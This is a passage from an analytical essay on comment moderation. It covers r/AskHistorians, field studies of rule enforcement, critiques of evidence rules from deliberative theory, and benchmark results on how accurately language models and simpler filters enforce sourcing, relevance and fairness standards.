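Few of the removed comments were unsourced answers about history. When the thread had 594 comments, a moderator counted 534 that only asked or complained about the missing ones. Reddit marks where comments have been removed, and the total it displayed included those no longer visible. Visitors expected hundreds of replies, found almost none, and broke the rule about staying on topic by asking why. A pinned explanation did not stop them. Enforcing the rules therefore led to most of the violations that moderators then had to deal with, so the share of comments removed is a poor measure of how many people failed to support a claim.

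Many regular readers like the strictness. One told Gilbert that they trusted r/AskHistorians more than the laxer r/history, and another said they would read less if the moderators relaxed. In the moderators' 2016 survey, 91.6% of respondents thought the level of moderation was about right. The strictness also makes readers more likely to see a good answer. Reddit places popular comments higher, which favours early replies. A contributor with recognised expertise described arriving hours late to find that a weak answer had already won 30 or 40 votes, while his own reached eight or ten people. A moderator who examined each month's 50 most popular questions over two years found that 96% had received a response.

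These benefits depend on a lot of unpaid work. Moderators may have to judge whether an answer is historically sound, and some do the research themselves. One cycled to a library to read a paywalled journal article. Moderators also face anger from people whose comments they remove. Gilbert's interviewees described death and rape threats, and one received 200 messages in 40 minutes from somebody they had banned. One woman posed as a man to avoid sexual harassment.

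How much the rules harm newcomers is harder to judge. Some of the removed comments came from people who had arrived from Reddit's front page, and one would have preferred speculation or anecdotes to a page of deletions. Others insulted the moderators or compared them to Hitler. Yet r/AskHistorians grew from about 594,000 subscribers in April 2017 to more than a million by September 2019, so strict rules did not stop it from growing. But a forum can gain subscribers while few of them dare to write. Gilbert did not interview the people whose comments were removed, and acknowledges that most participants in the study viewed r/AskHistorians favourably. The survey has the same weakness, since people who disliked the rules had less reason to be there to answer it.

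### Compliance, participation and quality

Describing all of these results as "better" discussion would blur three different outcomes: whether people follow the rule, how much they take part, and whether the discussion serves its purpose. On the Mill Road page, that purpose might be to help readers understand what a lower speed limit would do and why people disagree about it.

| Study | Compliance | Participation | Quality |
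|---|---|---|---|
| Rules shown on r/science (Matias) | More newcomer comments allowed to stay | 70% more newcomer comments | Not measured |
| Drafts checked on Reddit (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | A larger share of posts stayed up | 13% fewer posts submitted | Comments, views and upvotes as stand-ins |
| Comments removed on r/ChangeMyView (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Fewer violations in the next comment | No effect shown on length or depth of replies | No effect shown on votes or persuasion |
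| Comments deleted on Facebook (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Fewer later violations | Less commenting at first, then recovery | Not measured |

All four studies counted a comment as compliant if moderators or software left it alone. This measure doesn't distinguish people who learned to follow the rules from people who learned to avoid attention, for example by rewording a threat or attaching a useless link. It also reflects any mistakes in enforcement, including those caused by human moderators' political leanings.

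The Post Guidance paper makes the strongest claim that quality improved. People with the tool received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes on their posts, and other users reported their posts less often. Some of the increase came from more of their posts staying up, where people could read them. Their posts also competed for attention with posts by people who did not have the tool, and the researchers acknowledge that the advantage might shrink if everybody had it. Popularity is also a poor measure of a debate's quality. Lee's "idiot" might draw more replies than Priya's report, and a well-sourced account of drainage budgets might draw none.

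r/ChangeMyView has a better measure, because a person who posts an opinion there can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. A delta records that an argument worked on somebody who disagreed with it. It does not record whether the argument was sound, but it is much closer to the purpose of the forum than a vote. On that measure, Srinivasan and colleagues could not show that removals helped.

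Another study, by Fang and colleagues, examined whether rule changes affect the structure of discussions. They checked the posted rules of 967 subreddits and found 948 changes in 487 of them between April 2018 and August 2019. They sorted the rules into community values (such as respect), content restrictions (including relevance and verifiability) and rules about the form of a post. They then mapped who replied to whom before and after each change, and compared the result with that of a similar subreddit that had kept its rules.

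Each additional content restriction was associated with participants exchanging replies with about 0.6 more people on average, although the researchers had expected restrictions to reduce interaction. Rules about form, such as a template or a fixed thread for a topic, were associated with tighter clusters of people who all replied to one another and with slightly more evenly spread interaction. Neither type of rule was associated with a significant change in the number of active users.

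The first of these results is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the category of content restrictions also includes bans on adverts and repeated posts. Moderators often change rules in response to other changes, such as a rush of new members, and a comparison subreddit may not be going through the same changes. Talking to more people may be a sign of openness or the result of an argument. The map shows that people replied to one another, but not whether they addressed each other's points.

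*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) analysed 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits, along with members' comments about how those subreddits were run. After moderators added a rule, the share of these comments that were favourable rose by 0.61 percentage points and the unfavourable share fell by 0.77, but the effect wore off after about six months. Subreddits whose rules tell people what to do had more favourable comments than similar ones without such rules, while the reverse held for rules that tell people what not to do. A newspaper might therefore do better to write "link to your source" than "no unsourced claims". But members' opinion of a rule may not match its effect on the discussion.

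*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, the paper behind the four-week Reddit experiment that Petrova reported, has the controlled design needed to answer this question. The researchers created six subreddits and randomly assigned people to them. Two were moderated, two had paid participants, and two were left alone. But the moderation emphasised civility, and the aim was to even out participation, so the experiment does not test a rule about evidence.

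Researchers can already score the quality of a discussion, and the standards that Friess and colleagues list could be used for this. Studies still need to combine such scores with random assignment of a sourcing or relevance rule. A newspaper could apply its sourcing rule to a random half of its threads, then ask readers who were not told which threads had the rule to judge whether claims were supported and objections answered. It could also test what those readers learned about the subject.

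### Whose evidence counts

A rule could raise all of those scores and still be objectionable, because the scores may be based on the same assumptions as the rule about what a good contribution looks like. Two political theorists made this argument in the 1990s against the idea that democracy works best when citizens exchange reasons.

Iris Marion Young, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), argued that the norms of deliberation favor formal, general and calm speech, which comes more easily to people with a certain education and social position. Other people fall silent, or speak and are not taken seriously. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as political communication alongside argument. Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), cited jury research in which higher-status people tended to talk more and have more influence. Asking everyone to be reasonable does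 not fix this, because listeners bring their own ideas about who sounds reasonable. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own way, without first turning it into a case for the common good.

The disagreement is clearest over bans on anecdotes. Both r/AskHistorians and r/science have one, although the message in Matias's experiment did not mention r/science's ban. The argument for a ban is strongest when people use a story to answer a statistical question. One person's bad experience with a drug does not refute a trial that found it works for most patients, but a vivid story can easily persuade readers more than a table of results. The poster in r/Conspiracy who used reports of illness after vaccination as evidence about the risk of vaccines made this kind of mistake on a larger scale.

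Yet the patient may know something that the trial did not measure, such as a side effect that nobody asked about. Young's *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) gives a stronger example. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women had no accepted way to complain about it. They came to recognise it as a shared problem, and to name it, by telling one another what had happened at work. A strict sourcing rule would have removed these early stories because there was no study to cite, and without them there might have been no studies later.

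Ruth's comment about her son is similar. Though poor evidence that a lower limit would reduce injuries across the town, it is good evidence that somebody was hurt outside the school in March. Readers may also learn something from it about the crossing that is not in Priya's report.

Defenders of evidence rules can reply that discussions without them are not neutral either. Gilbert's account of r/AskHistorians partly supports them. Most of the forum's readers were young white men, and moderators believed that a page ordered by votes would reflect what that audience already thought. Removing jokes about the women in the photographs left room for an answer that treated them as people who may have had no real choice. One user wrote that the discussion had changed their mind. The moderators used a demanding standard to help the people Young and Sanders worried about, by protecting a perspective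 that voters would probably have buried.

But the people in the photographs did not speak in that thread. An expert spoke about them, using published scholarship. That is a gain, but Sanders asked for people to be heard in their own voices. The studies of enforcement cannot show how often rules prevent this, because none of them recorded the education or social position of the people whose comments were removed. Post Guidance had similar effects on newcomers and regulars, but both groups can include people of any education or social position.

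A more practical reply is that different forums can have different rules. r/AskHistorians exists to give accurate answers about events at least 20 years old, and people who want to swap memories can go elsewhere. Excluding memories would make little sense on a page where a council asks residents what it is like to live on Mill Road. Having different rules works only if people have another forum that matters as much. If the council reads only the page with the sourcing rule, Ruth can post on the other one, but the council won't see what she writes.

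A forum can also make room for personal accounts on the same page. In recent years the moderators of r/science have pinned a comment to threads, allowed anecdotes in the replies to it, and removed them elsewhere. This is better than deleting the stories, because researchers and other patients can still find them. But it also marks the stories as a side matter, which is close to the problem Young described of people being admitted to a discussion but not taken seriously within it.

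The newspaper could instead require sources for only some claims. Ruth would need no source to write that a car hit her son, but she would need one to write that the road is the most dangerous in the county. This keeps her story next to Priya's report, so readers can use each to correct the other, and still requires evidence for claims where it could exist. A moderator applying this rule has to work out what each sentence claims and whether the writer is in a position to know, which can't be done by searching for links or question marks.

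## How an AI model judges whether a comment breaks a rule

Wikipedia's and Reddit's tools matched patterns without interpreting what people wrote. A language model can interpret text, so it can at least attempt to enforce the rule the newspaper might want, which requires sources for factual claims but not for people's accounts of what happened to them. For example, enforcing the sourcing and relevance rules on Priya's comment on the Mill Road page, which links to the next town's report, takes seven steps: finding the factual claims, deciding which need a source, fetching the linked page, checking that it supports the claim, judging relevance, matching the result to a written rule, and choosing an action.

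The first step, identifying what a comment claims, is difficult. Priya states that the other town lowered its limit and that injuries then fell by a fifth. She also implies that the lower limit caused the fall, which is why she posted. A model that checks only what she stated will miss the weakest part of her argument, but a model that checks the implication may hold her to something she didn't write. Deciding which claims need a source is also difficult. Priya's figure needs one and Ruth's account of her son's injury does not, but "drivers ignore the limit there" could be a guess or something the writer has seen from a window.

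If the link is dead or the report is behind a paywall, a model can't open it and has to guess from the title. Even if the model can open the report, it might search for "a fifth", find it and stop before reaching Lee's page 9. The report supports Priya's number but not what she implies with it.

Whether another town's results are relevant depends on how similar the roads are, which people in the thread may dispute. A rule such as "factual claims need a source" doesn't specify whether a source that supports half of an argument is enough. Finally, the moderator has to decide whether to ask the commenter a question or to label, hide or remove the comment.

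If a system got each of the seven steps right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all seven right for only 70% of comments. Some mistakes would not change the outcome, so this is only a rough guide to how often the verdict would be right. In practice, a forum may send the comment and the forum's rules to one model in a single prompt and get back a verdict, making it hard to tell which step failed.

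### What the text of a comment does not show

Most moderation tools rely on violations that a reader can see in the text, such as Lee's "idiot". Priya's comment would look the same if the linked report said that injuries had risen. In *New Atlantis 2.0*, Keren, Barnoy and Freiman call this the "violation-identification problem". Breaches of epistemic norms are typically "non-manifest", meaning that they aren't visible in the text, so filters and reporting systems that work for insults will work badly for misinformation or poor evidence. They conclude that forums should rely less on moderation designed for civility and more on designs modelled on good offline practices of inquiry.

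A missing link is easy to see, but the text doesn't show whether the claim needed one. It also doesn't show whether the writer has evidence, such as a traffic study in Tom's case, and would produce it if asked.

The strength of the argument depends on what the moderator can look up. A volunteer with 300 comments to read will not open Priya's report, and so will almost never notice a misused source. Software that opens every link could reveal many hidden violations, but it could not check facts that nobody has written down, such as what Ruth saw in March or whether Tom believes what he says.

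### Opening the source

A recent trial shows how far AI fact-checking has come. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, describes how he tuned an AI agent, a model that can search and act over many steps, on a couple of hundred examples in November 2026. He then left it to check 82 new photos from X overnight.

One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game together in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed that the shelf behind them held Xbox copies of the game, which did not reach North American stores until June 2005. Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which he wore different clothes,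 and matched the parked car, the truck's taillight and the pattern on the wall in the two pictures.

The wording of those posts did not show that they were false, so the trial is good evidence against the strongest version of the violation-identification problem. Software can find some non-manifest violations in large numbers without supervision. Caulfield thinks that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process.

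The trial doesn't show how often the agent was wrong. Caulfield gives no error rate, chose which examples to publish, and says the results need human validation. In many cases the agent mainly found that someone had already debunked the same picture or an earlier version of it. Few of the claims on a local comment page will have been checked before. If no one has counted the cars in the side streets off Mill Road, for example, even a diligent search will find no evidence for or against a claim about them.

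A good fact-check also may not give a moderator a usable verdict. One of the posts said that President Kennedy's back brace caused his death. Caulfield added a manual test for an AI watermark, which showed that AI had made or edited one of the pictures. According to the finished fact-check, Kennedy did wear a brace, but a published medical review describes its role in his death as disputed. That answer is useful to a reader, but a moderator enforcing a rule against false claims would still have to decide whether a disputed claim counts as false.

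The newspaper could have two people read the linked pages for 200 comments and decide independently whether each page supports the comment. Comparing their answers with the software's would show how often the software rejected good citations and how often it accepted bad ones. Accepting bad citations matters more if the newspaper wants to stop people from posting links just for show, but if the penalty is removing the comment, rejecting good citations matters more.

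### Matching a comment to a written rule

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PluRule*, tested the rule-matching step with 13,371 violations from 1,989 Reddit communities. In each case, a moderator had replied to a comment and named the rule it broke. The researchers paired each of these comments with one from the same discussion that had drawn no such reply. A model saw one comment at a time, along with the community's rules, and had to pick the broken rule or answer that the comment broke none. Half the comments broke no rule, so a program that always answered "none" would score 50%.

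GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model at the time of the test, had a best score of 57.7%. The best of three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL reached 52.4%, and several versions scored below 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules and 63% on rules against self-promotion, but 47% on rules requiring evidence and 44% on rules about relevance. Evidence and relevance rules matter most for an epistemic moderator, and on both GPT-5.2 did worse than a program that never flagged anything.

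Kachwala and colleagues give an example from a discussion of a hotel development in Santa Monica. One user told another that they must work for "Dell", said that Dell avoided taxes on the hotel, and ended with a crude insult. The moderator cited the community's rule against calling people paid shills without proof. GPT-5.2 instead chose the rule about respecting others, and its printed reasoning mentioned only the insult.

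The mistake fits the violation-identification problem, because the insult was easier to spot than the missing proof. But the comment arguably broke both rules, and the test accepts only one answer. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for assuming that violations never overlap and that rules stay the same. A forum that cited the wrong rule would still remove the comment, but it would give the author a misleading reason.

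The researchers' answer key has other weaknesses. They matched moderators' comments from as far back as 2005 to the rules in force in November 2025, although 96 of 100 hand-checked labels were right. They also counted a comment as acceptable if no moderator had replied to it. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated that Reddit's moderators removed only about one in ten violating comments in 2020. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent false positives may therefore be violations that nobody acted on. Such missed violations can't explain its false negatives. With the full context, it named the right rule for only 42.6% of the comments that moderators had acted on.

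Newer models will probably score higher, but greater capability may not be enough on its own. Setting GPT-5.2 to reason for longer made no significant difference to its score, and showing it the thread, the original post and the images raised the score by less than three points. The model may lack knowledge of how each community applies its rules, which appears in neither the comment nor the rulebook.

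### Learning from past decisions

Earlier work supports that explanation. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tested models on comments from 97 subreddits in 2016 and 2017. Moderators had removed half of the comments. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of removed comments a model catches with the share of comments it flags that had been removed. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the written rules. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67. A much smaller model, trained on each subreddit's past removals, scored 0.81.

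Kim and colleagues suggest that the rules added little partly because most violations are things ChatGPT already treats as bad, such as insults and spam, and partly because the written rules leave out the criteria moderators use. For example, an outsider would not guess from the rules of r/politics that the phrase "do you speak english" was a strong sign that moderators would remove a comment. People used it there to accuse one another of being Russian spies.

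A forum can supply this knowledge by showing a model earlier decisions, without training it. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tried this on PluRule with Jev v1.13 and Laya v0.3, which read ordinary text but return a choice and a confidence score instead of writing an answer. For each comment, software found the five most similar earlier comments from the same subreddit and gave the model the moderators' decisions on them.

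These precedents raised Jev's score from 52.0% to 56.4% across the whole test set, and from 56.1% to 67.8% in the six largest communities, which include r/ChangeMyView and a forum about Israel and Palestine. Laya scored below 50% with or without them. Precedents don't help every model, and they help most where there are many past moderator decisions to copy. The gains also vary by type of rule.

| Share of answers correct | Test comments | GPT-5.2, rules and full context | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents |
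|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 934 | 69% | 62.2% | 65.3% |
| Evidence-based | 92 | 47% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| On-topic | 68 | 51% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Relevance | 66 | 44% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| Always answering "no rules broken" | Any | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The samples for the three epistemic categories are small. With 92 comments, a model guessing at random could easily score 55%, so the results don't show that either model can reliably enforce evidence rules. GPT-5.2 also received more of the surrounding discussion than Jev did, so their scores are not directly comparable. Mazzoni and Failla did not test a general-purpose language model with precedents, which would be the most useful comparison for a forum choosing a system now.

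Precedents have limits. For relevance violations, the five retrieved cases included one under the right rule only 9% of the time, compared with 65% for evidence rules and 52% for civility. A newspaper that had just adopted a relevance rule would have no precedents for it. Once it had collected some decisions, it would also need to be satisfied with them, because, as Mazzoni and Failla point out, precedents can reproduce past inconsistency or bias.

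The main alternative is to train a model. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of forums, to identify which rule was broken. The models performed better than earlier systems and also worked for communities and rules that were not in the training data, so they may help forums without a long history.

A moderator who gives good comments more prominence has to recognise quality as well as violations. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise quality, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/science, r/AskHistorians and r/PoliticalDiscussion. Models had to separate the comments with the top 5% of scores in each community from those in the bottom 70%. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a valued comment above an ordinary one. Guessing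 gives an AUROC of 0.5.

With prompting alone, GPT-4o got the best result, 0.62, when it also saw the comment being answered and a description of the community. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini did worse. A small model trained separately on each community reached 0.74. With simple prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued.

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes to identify their causes. The model marked down short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort, and it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or lacked the nuance that expert communities such as r/AskHistorians expect. A model with both tendencies would underrate Lee's comment, which makes a useful point about page 9 but includes an insult, and overrate a confident paragraph with no support for its claims.

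These comments date from 2016 and 2017, and newer models may judge comments better. Votes are also a doubtful measure of quality, so the result is better evidence of whether a model can predict a community's preferences than of whether it can recognise a good argument.

### When human moderators disagree

Each of these tests scores models against decisions by human moderators or voters, so it matters how consistent the humans are. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them. Most of the subreddits were political or controversial, such as r/moderatepolitics, r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The logs contain 4.3 million approvals and removals. The paper counts a case as disputed if one moderator approved an item and another removed it, whether the moderators were humans or bots. Disputed cases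 accounted for 13.5% of all actions, and 46% of the actions in disputed cases were in cases that involved a bot.

In disputed cases, bots that acted first removed the item 95% of the time, while human moderators who acted first approved it 69% of the time. In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, a human approved the item straight after the bot removed it.

The researchers used logs only up to the end of November 2022 to exclude any effect of ChatGPT, so these bots were mostly simple filters. One removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a pattern meant to catch a banned topic. The finding shows that word filters remove too much, but it is weak evidence of how often a language model makes mistakes.

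Counting reversals can also overstate disagreement. A moderator who sets a filter to hold suspicious comments for checking, and then approves most of them, will produce many reversals without any disagreement. The paper also reports that 87% of disputed cases began with a bot and ended with a human. That is hard to reconcile with bots being involved in only 46%, unless the two figures count different things.

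Mistakes that nobody reviewed would not appear in the log as disputes. In political subreddits, filters for words such as "idiot" removed comments like "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and human moderators rarely reversed these removals. Such a filter would have removed Lee's comment, and the removal would have been logged as undisputed.

Human moderators also disagreed with each other, most often when a judgement depended on someone's intentions. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while moderators disagreed little about format rules. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, 51 more days of experience in the role than that colleague. Rules about relevance and evidence are probably disputed less than trolling but more than format, because a moderator can see that a link is missing but may have to judge intent when a link is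 misleading.

In a separate test, Alipour and colleagues ran Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen 7B and 32B, Gemini Flash and GPT-5 Mini on 24,000 cases from the same logs. All of these models are weaker than the best current systems. Each was given a comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases where humans had acted without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where humans had disagreed with one another.

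The researchers infer that disputed cases are inherently harder and that better models may not solve them. The first claim is well supported for a model that sees only the comment and the rules. But the human moderators could also read the thread and look up the author's history, and a model with the same information might do better. The stronger argument for the researchers' view is that if two moderators disagree and the experiment counts the later decision as correct, the model partly has to predict who happened to act last.

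The same problem appears among paid professionals. Barnoy found that the automated system and the professional moderators on AOL agreed on six of the ten uncivil comments. Given how often each approved comments, they would have agreed on about five by chance. They agreed on both personal attacks and both violent comments, and disagreed on both examples of hate speech. Ten comments are too few to give a reliable rate of agreement, but they don't suggest a shared standard that a model could simply learn.

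Users who wanted a comment removed did not always agree on the reason either. When they gave one of the five civil categories as their reason, it matched the category the researchers had in mind 61% of the time. In 6% of all removal decisions, users gave reasons such as "untrue" or "misleading", although the researchers had chosen the comments as examples of incivility. Barnoy and colleagues found wider disagreement about epistemic norms than about civil ones, so the correct answers in a test of evidence rules would probably be even less certain.

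### How many removals would be wrong

A model's score on a balanced test can mislead about how it would perform on a real forum, where most comments are acceptable. Park and colleagues estimated that 4.28% of comments on 97 popular subreddits in 2020–21 broke widely shared norms, nearly all of them about civility, compared with 6.25% in 2016. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments and 500 of them (5%) are violations.

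GPT-5.2, given the full context, named the right rule for 42.6% of violating comments and correctly cleared 72.7% of acceptable ones. At those rates, in a forum with 500 violations among 10,000 comments, it would catch 213 violations and flag 2,594 acceptable comments. If the forum removed all of these, 92% of the removals would be mistakes. The model might also flag some of the other 287 violations under the wrong rule, but even if the forum removed all of those too, 84% of removals would still be mistakes.

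The table shows the same calculation with Jev's results from the six largest communities, where precedents helped most. For Jev, a violation counts as caught even if the model named the wrong rule.

| Per 10,000 comments, 500 of them violations | Violations caught | Acceptable comments removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, rules and full context | 213 | 2,594 | 92% |
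| Jev, rules and precedents | 372 | 2,565 | 87% |
| Jev, precedents only | 343 | 1,767 | 84% |

Jev caught far more violations than GPT-5.2, but a nearly identical share of its removals were wrong. Acceptable comments outnumber violations by 19 to one, so the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. GPT-5.2 would have to flag no more than 2.2% of acceptable comments for half of its removals to be right.

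Real forums would probably see fewer false positives than this. The acceptable comments in PluRule came from discussions where someone had broken a rule, and the researchers favored unpopular ones when selecting them, so they were harder to recognize as acceptable than ordinary comments. Newer models should also make fewer mistakes. These numbers illustrate how a mediocre detector performs when violations are rare and don't predict results for any particular forum.

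The share of comments that break a rule also depends on the rule. On r/ChangeMyView fewer than one post in 20 contained a link, so a strict sourcing rule might make a large share of comments violations. If 30% broke the rule and GPT-5.2's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly remove 1,278 comments and wrongly remove 1,911. The share of removals that were wrong would fall to 60%, which would make the model look more accurate only because the rule forbids more. The forum would lose nearly a third of its comments.

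In August 2026 Reddit widened access to Rules Hub, a tool in which language models judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a rule that moderators have written in plain language. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit had tested the tool in more than 700 communities, was opening it to all new communities, and plans for it eventually to replace the enforcement functions of the keyword-based AutoModerator. Social Media Today reports that moderators can choose which rules to enforce automatically and whether a comment that triggers one is queued, filtered or removed. They can also preview a rule's effects and read logs of the tool's decisions.

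Sending flagged comments to a queue avoids wrong removals if somebody reads the queue. At GPT-5.2's rates, a person would have to read 2,807 comments to find 213 violations, or about 13 per violation. At 30 seconds a comment, that would take more than 23 hours.

Another option is to act only when the model is confident. In the six largest communities, Jev's confidence was at least 0.8 for 47% of its answers, and 81% of those were right, compared with 68% of all its answers. With a shortened version of the input and the full range of communities, 41% of answers reached that threshold and 68% of them were right. Laya reached the threshold too rarely for it to be of much use. These figures come from samples in which half the comments were violations, so a forum would need to test the threshold on its own mix of comments before letting software remove any.

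The forum could also ask commenters for a source instead of removing their comments. On Wikipedia, a prompt for a source stopped between 6% and 7% of the edits that people would otherwise have published. If the same share of people gave up on the Mill Road page, the discussion would lose about 170 of the 2,594 wrongly flagged comments. If 30% gave up, it would lose about 780, whereas automatic removal would remove all 2,594.

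## Whether errors fall evenly on different viewpoints

Flagging the 2,594 acceptable comments that GPT-5.2 would flag in that example would damage a debate far more if most of them came from one side. An even-handed result needs a careful definition, because people who accuse a moderator of bias may be using different standards, and a moderator can meet one while failing another.

### Three standards of fairness

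Suppose the Mill Road debate grows until each side has posted 1,000 comments. Opponents of the lower limit leave out a required source in 200 of their comments, and supporters do so in 100. An AI moderator removes comments that it judges to break the sourcing rule, regardless of side. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of the comments that comply.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
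| Comments that break the rule | 200 | 100 |
| Violations removed | 180 | 90 |
| Acceptable comments removed | 40 | 45 |
| All removals | 220 | 135 |
| Share of all comments removed | 22% | 13.5% |
| Share of acceptable comments removed | 5% | 5% |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 18% | 33% |

If fairness means equal removal rates, this moderator is unfair to opponents. If it means equal error rates, the moderator is fair, because on both sides people who followed the rule had a 5% risk of removal and people who broke it had a 90% risk. If it means that a removal is equally likely to be a mistake on either side, the moderator is unfair to supporters, since a third of the removals on their side were mistakes. *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, which examines comment moderation on YouTube, calls equal removal rates "independence" and equal error rates "separation".

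Each side can therefore cite an accurate figure as evidence of bias. The figures conflict because mistaken removals come from acceptable comments, while correct removals come from violations. The ratio of mistaken to correct removals is the false positive rate divided by the detection rate, multiplied by the ratio of acceptable comments to violations. This is 0.22 for opponents (0.05/0.9 × 800/200) and 0.5 for supporters (0.05/0.9 × 900/100). When the two sides break a rule at different rates, a moderator that makes any false positives cannot have both the same error rates for each side and the same share of removals that are mistaken. A perfect moderator would avoid this conflict but would still remove 200 comments from opponents and 100 from supporters.

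Meeting the other standards would mean treating the two sides differently. To remove only 135 of the opponents' comments, the moderator would have to leave up at least 65 of their violations. To lower the share of mistakes among the supporters' removals to 18% while still catching 90% of their violations, it could wrongly remove only 20 of their acceptable comments, or 2.2%. A supporter who cited a source would then be less than half as likely as an opponent who did the same to have the comment wrongly removed.

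Equal error rates are the best standard for a debate because they protect people who follow the rule, whatever their opinion. But somebody has to decide which comments actually broke the rule, and if those decisions favour one side, the error rates can look equal even though enforcement is biased. Equal error rates also don't show whether the forum should have adopted the rule, which might burden people like Ruth even if a moderator applies it evenly.

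### Unequal suspensions

Much of the public argument about biased moderation concerns removal rates. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh published in *Nature* with David Rand and three others. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #VoteBidenHarris2020 and half #Trump2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 4.5% of the Biden group and 19.6% of the Trump group.

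The researchers then examined the news sites that these people had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Critics could say that fact-checkers lean left, so the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the panel's ratings showed that the median Trump user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user. The Trump group still shared far more of them when only the Republicans' ratings counted.

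The study supports the limited conclusion that unequal suspensions are not proof of bias, since a neutral rule against sharing misinformation would also have produced them. The researchers accept that their analysis does not rule out bias. The similarity between the fourfold gap in links and the 4.4-fold gap in suspensions does not show that enforcement was even, because the first figure describes how many links a typical user shared and the second describes how many accounts Twitter suspended. If Twitter acted only against the heaviest offenders, a fourfold gap in typical behaviour could lead to a much larger or smaller gap in suspensions. As Reason notes, nobody outside the company knows for certain why it suspended these accounts. Comparing error rates would require knowing how many rule-abiding accounts Twitter suspended in each group.

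Which side shares more misinformation may also change with events. Reason points out that Trump supporters had more cause than Biden supporters to spread claims of a stolen election in 2020, and that Democrats probably shared more dubious excuses for losing in 2016. Rand says the argument would be the same if liberals were the ones sharing more misinformation and losing more accounts.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tried to avoid relying on expert raters by using Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. A note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it well. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% of proposed notes were on posts by Republicans and 40% were on posts by Democrats. Of the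 19,569 notes that counted as helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans.

The gap between the parties widened when notes required agreement from volunteers across the political divide. It should have shrunk if Democratic volunteers were just targeting their opponents. Republicans were not posting more either, according to a random sample of 474,394 posts. This is better evidence than ratings of whole news sites because volunteers assessed particular posts, but it leaves out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note about. If volunteers overlook their own side's mistakes and one side has more volunteers, the data would miss more of that side's violations.

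*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook's removals around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It measured how much of the engagement with each group of news pages had gone to posts that later disappeared. In all five political groups, from far left to far right, pages known for misinformation lost a larger share than other pages. But among pages without that reputation, those at the two extremes lost the most. Facebook may have made more mistakes with extreme pages, or those pages may have broken other rules. The labels don't show which, because they describe a page's reputation rather than each post. An audit that compared only left with right could miss a moderator that is harsher on both extremes than on the centre.

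### When the ratings are in dispute

The balanced panel matters because a rule requiring good sources needs a standard for what counts as good. NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two companies that score news outlets for reliability, each offer one, but conservative groups object to both. The Media Research Center complained that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets an average of 27 points higher than right-wing ones on a 100-point scale. conwebwatch's *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard* quotes the complaint in order to attack it. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, made a similar complaint about Ad Fontes, which gave The Washington Post 38.37 for reliability and *The Ben Shapiro Show* 24.61.

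A gap in average scores, like a gap in removals, does not by itself prove bias. Complexity Science Hub (2025), a research institute in Vienna, reported a study that found no sign of bias in how NewsGuard selected or scored conservative sources. The researchers attributed the gap to the large number of right-wing sites in the United States with low professional standards. According to ScienceBlog, NewsGuard's scores also agree with those of other fact-checking organisations. This agreement is better evidence against careless scoring than against political bias, since the raters may share the same leanings.

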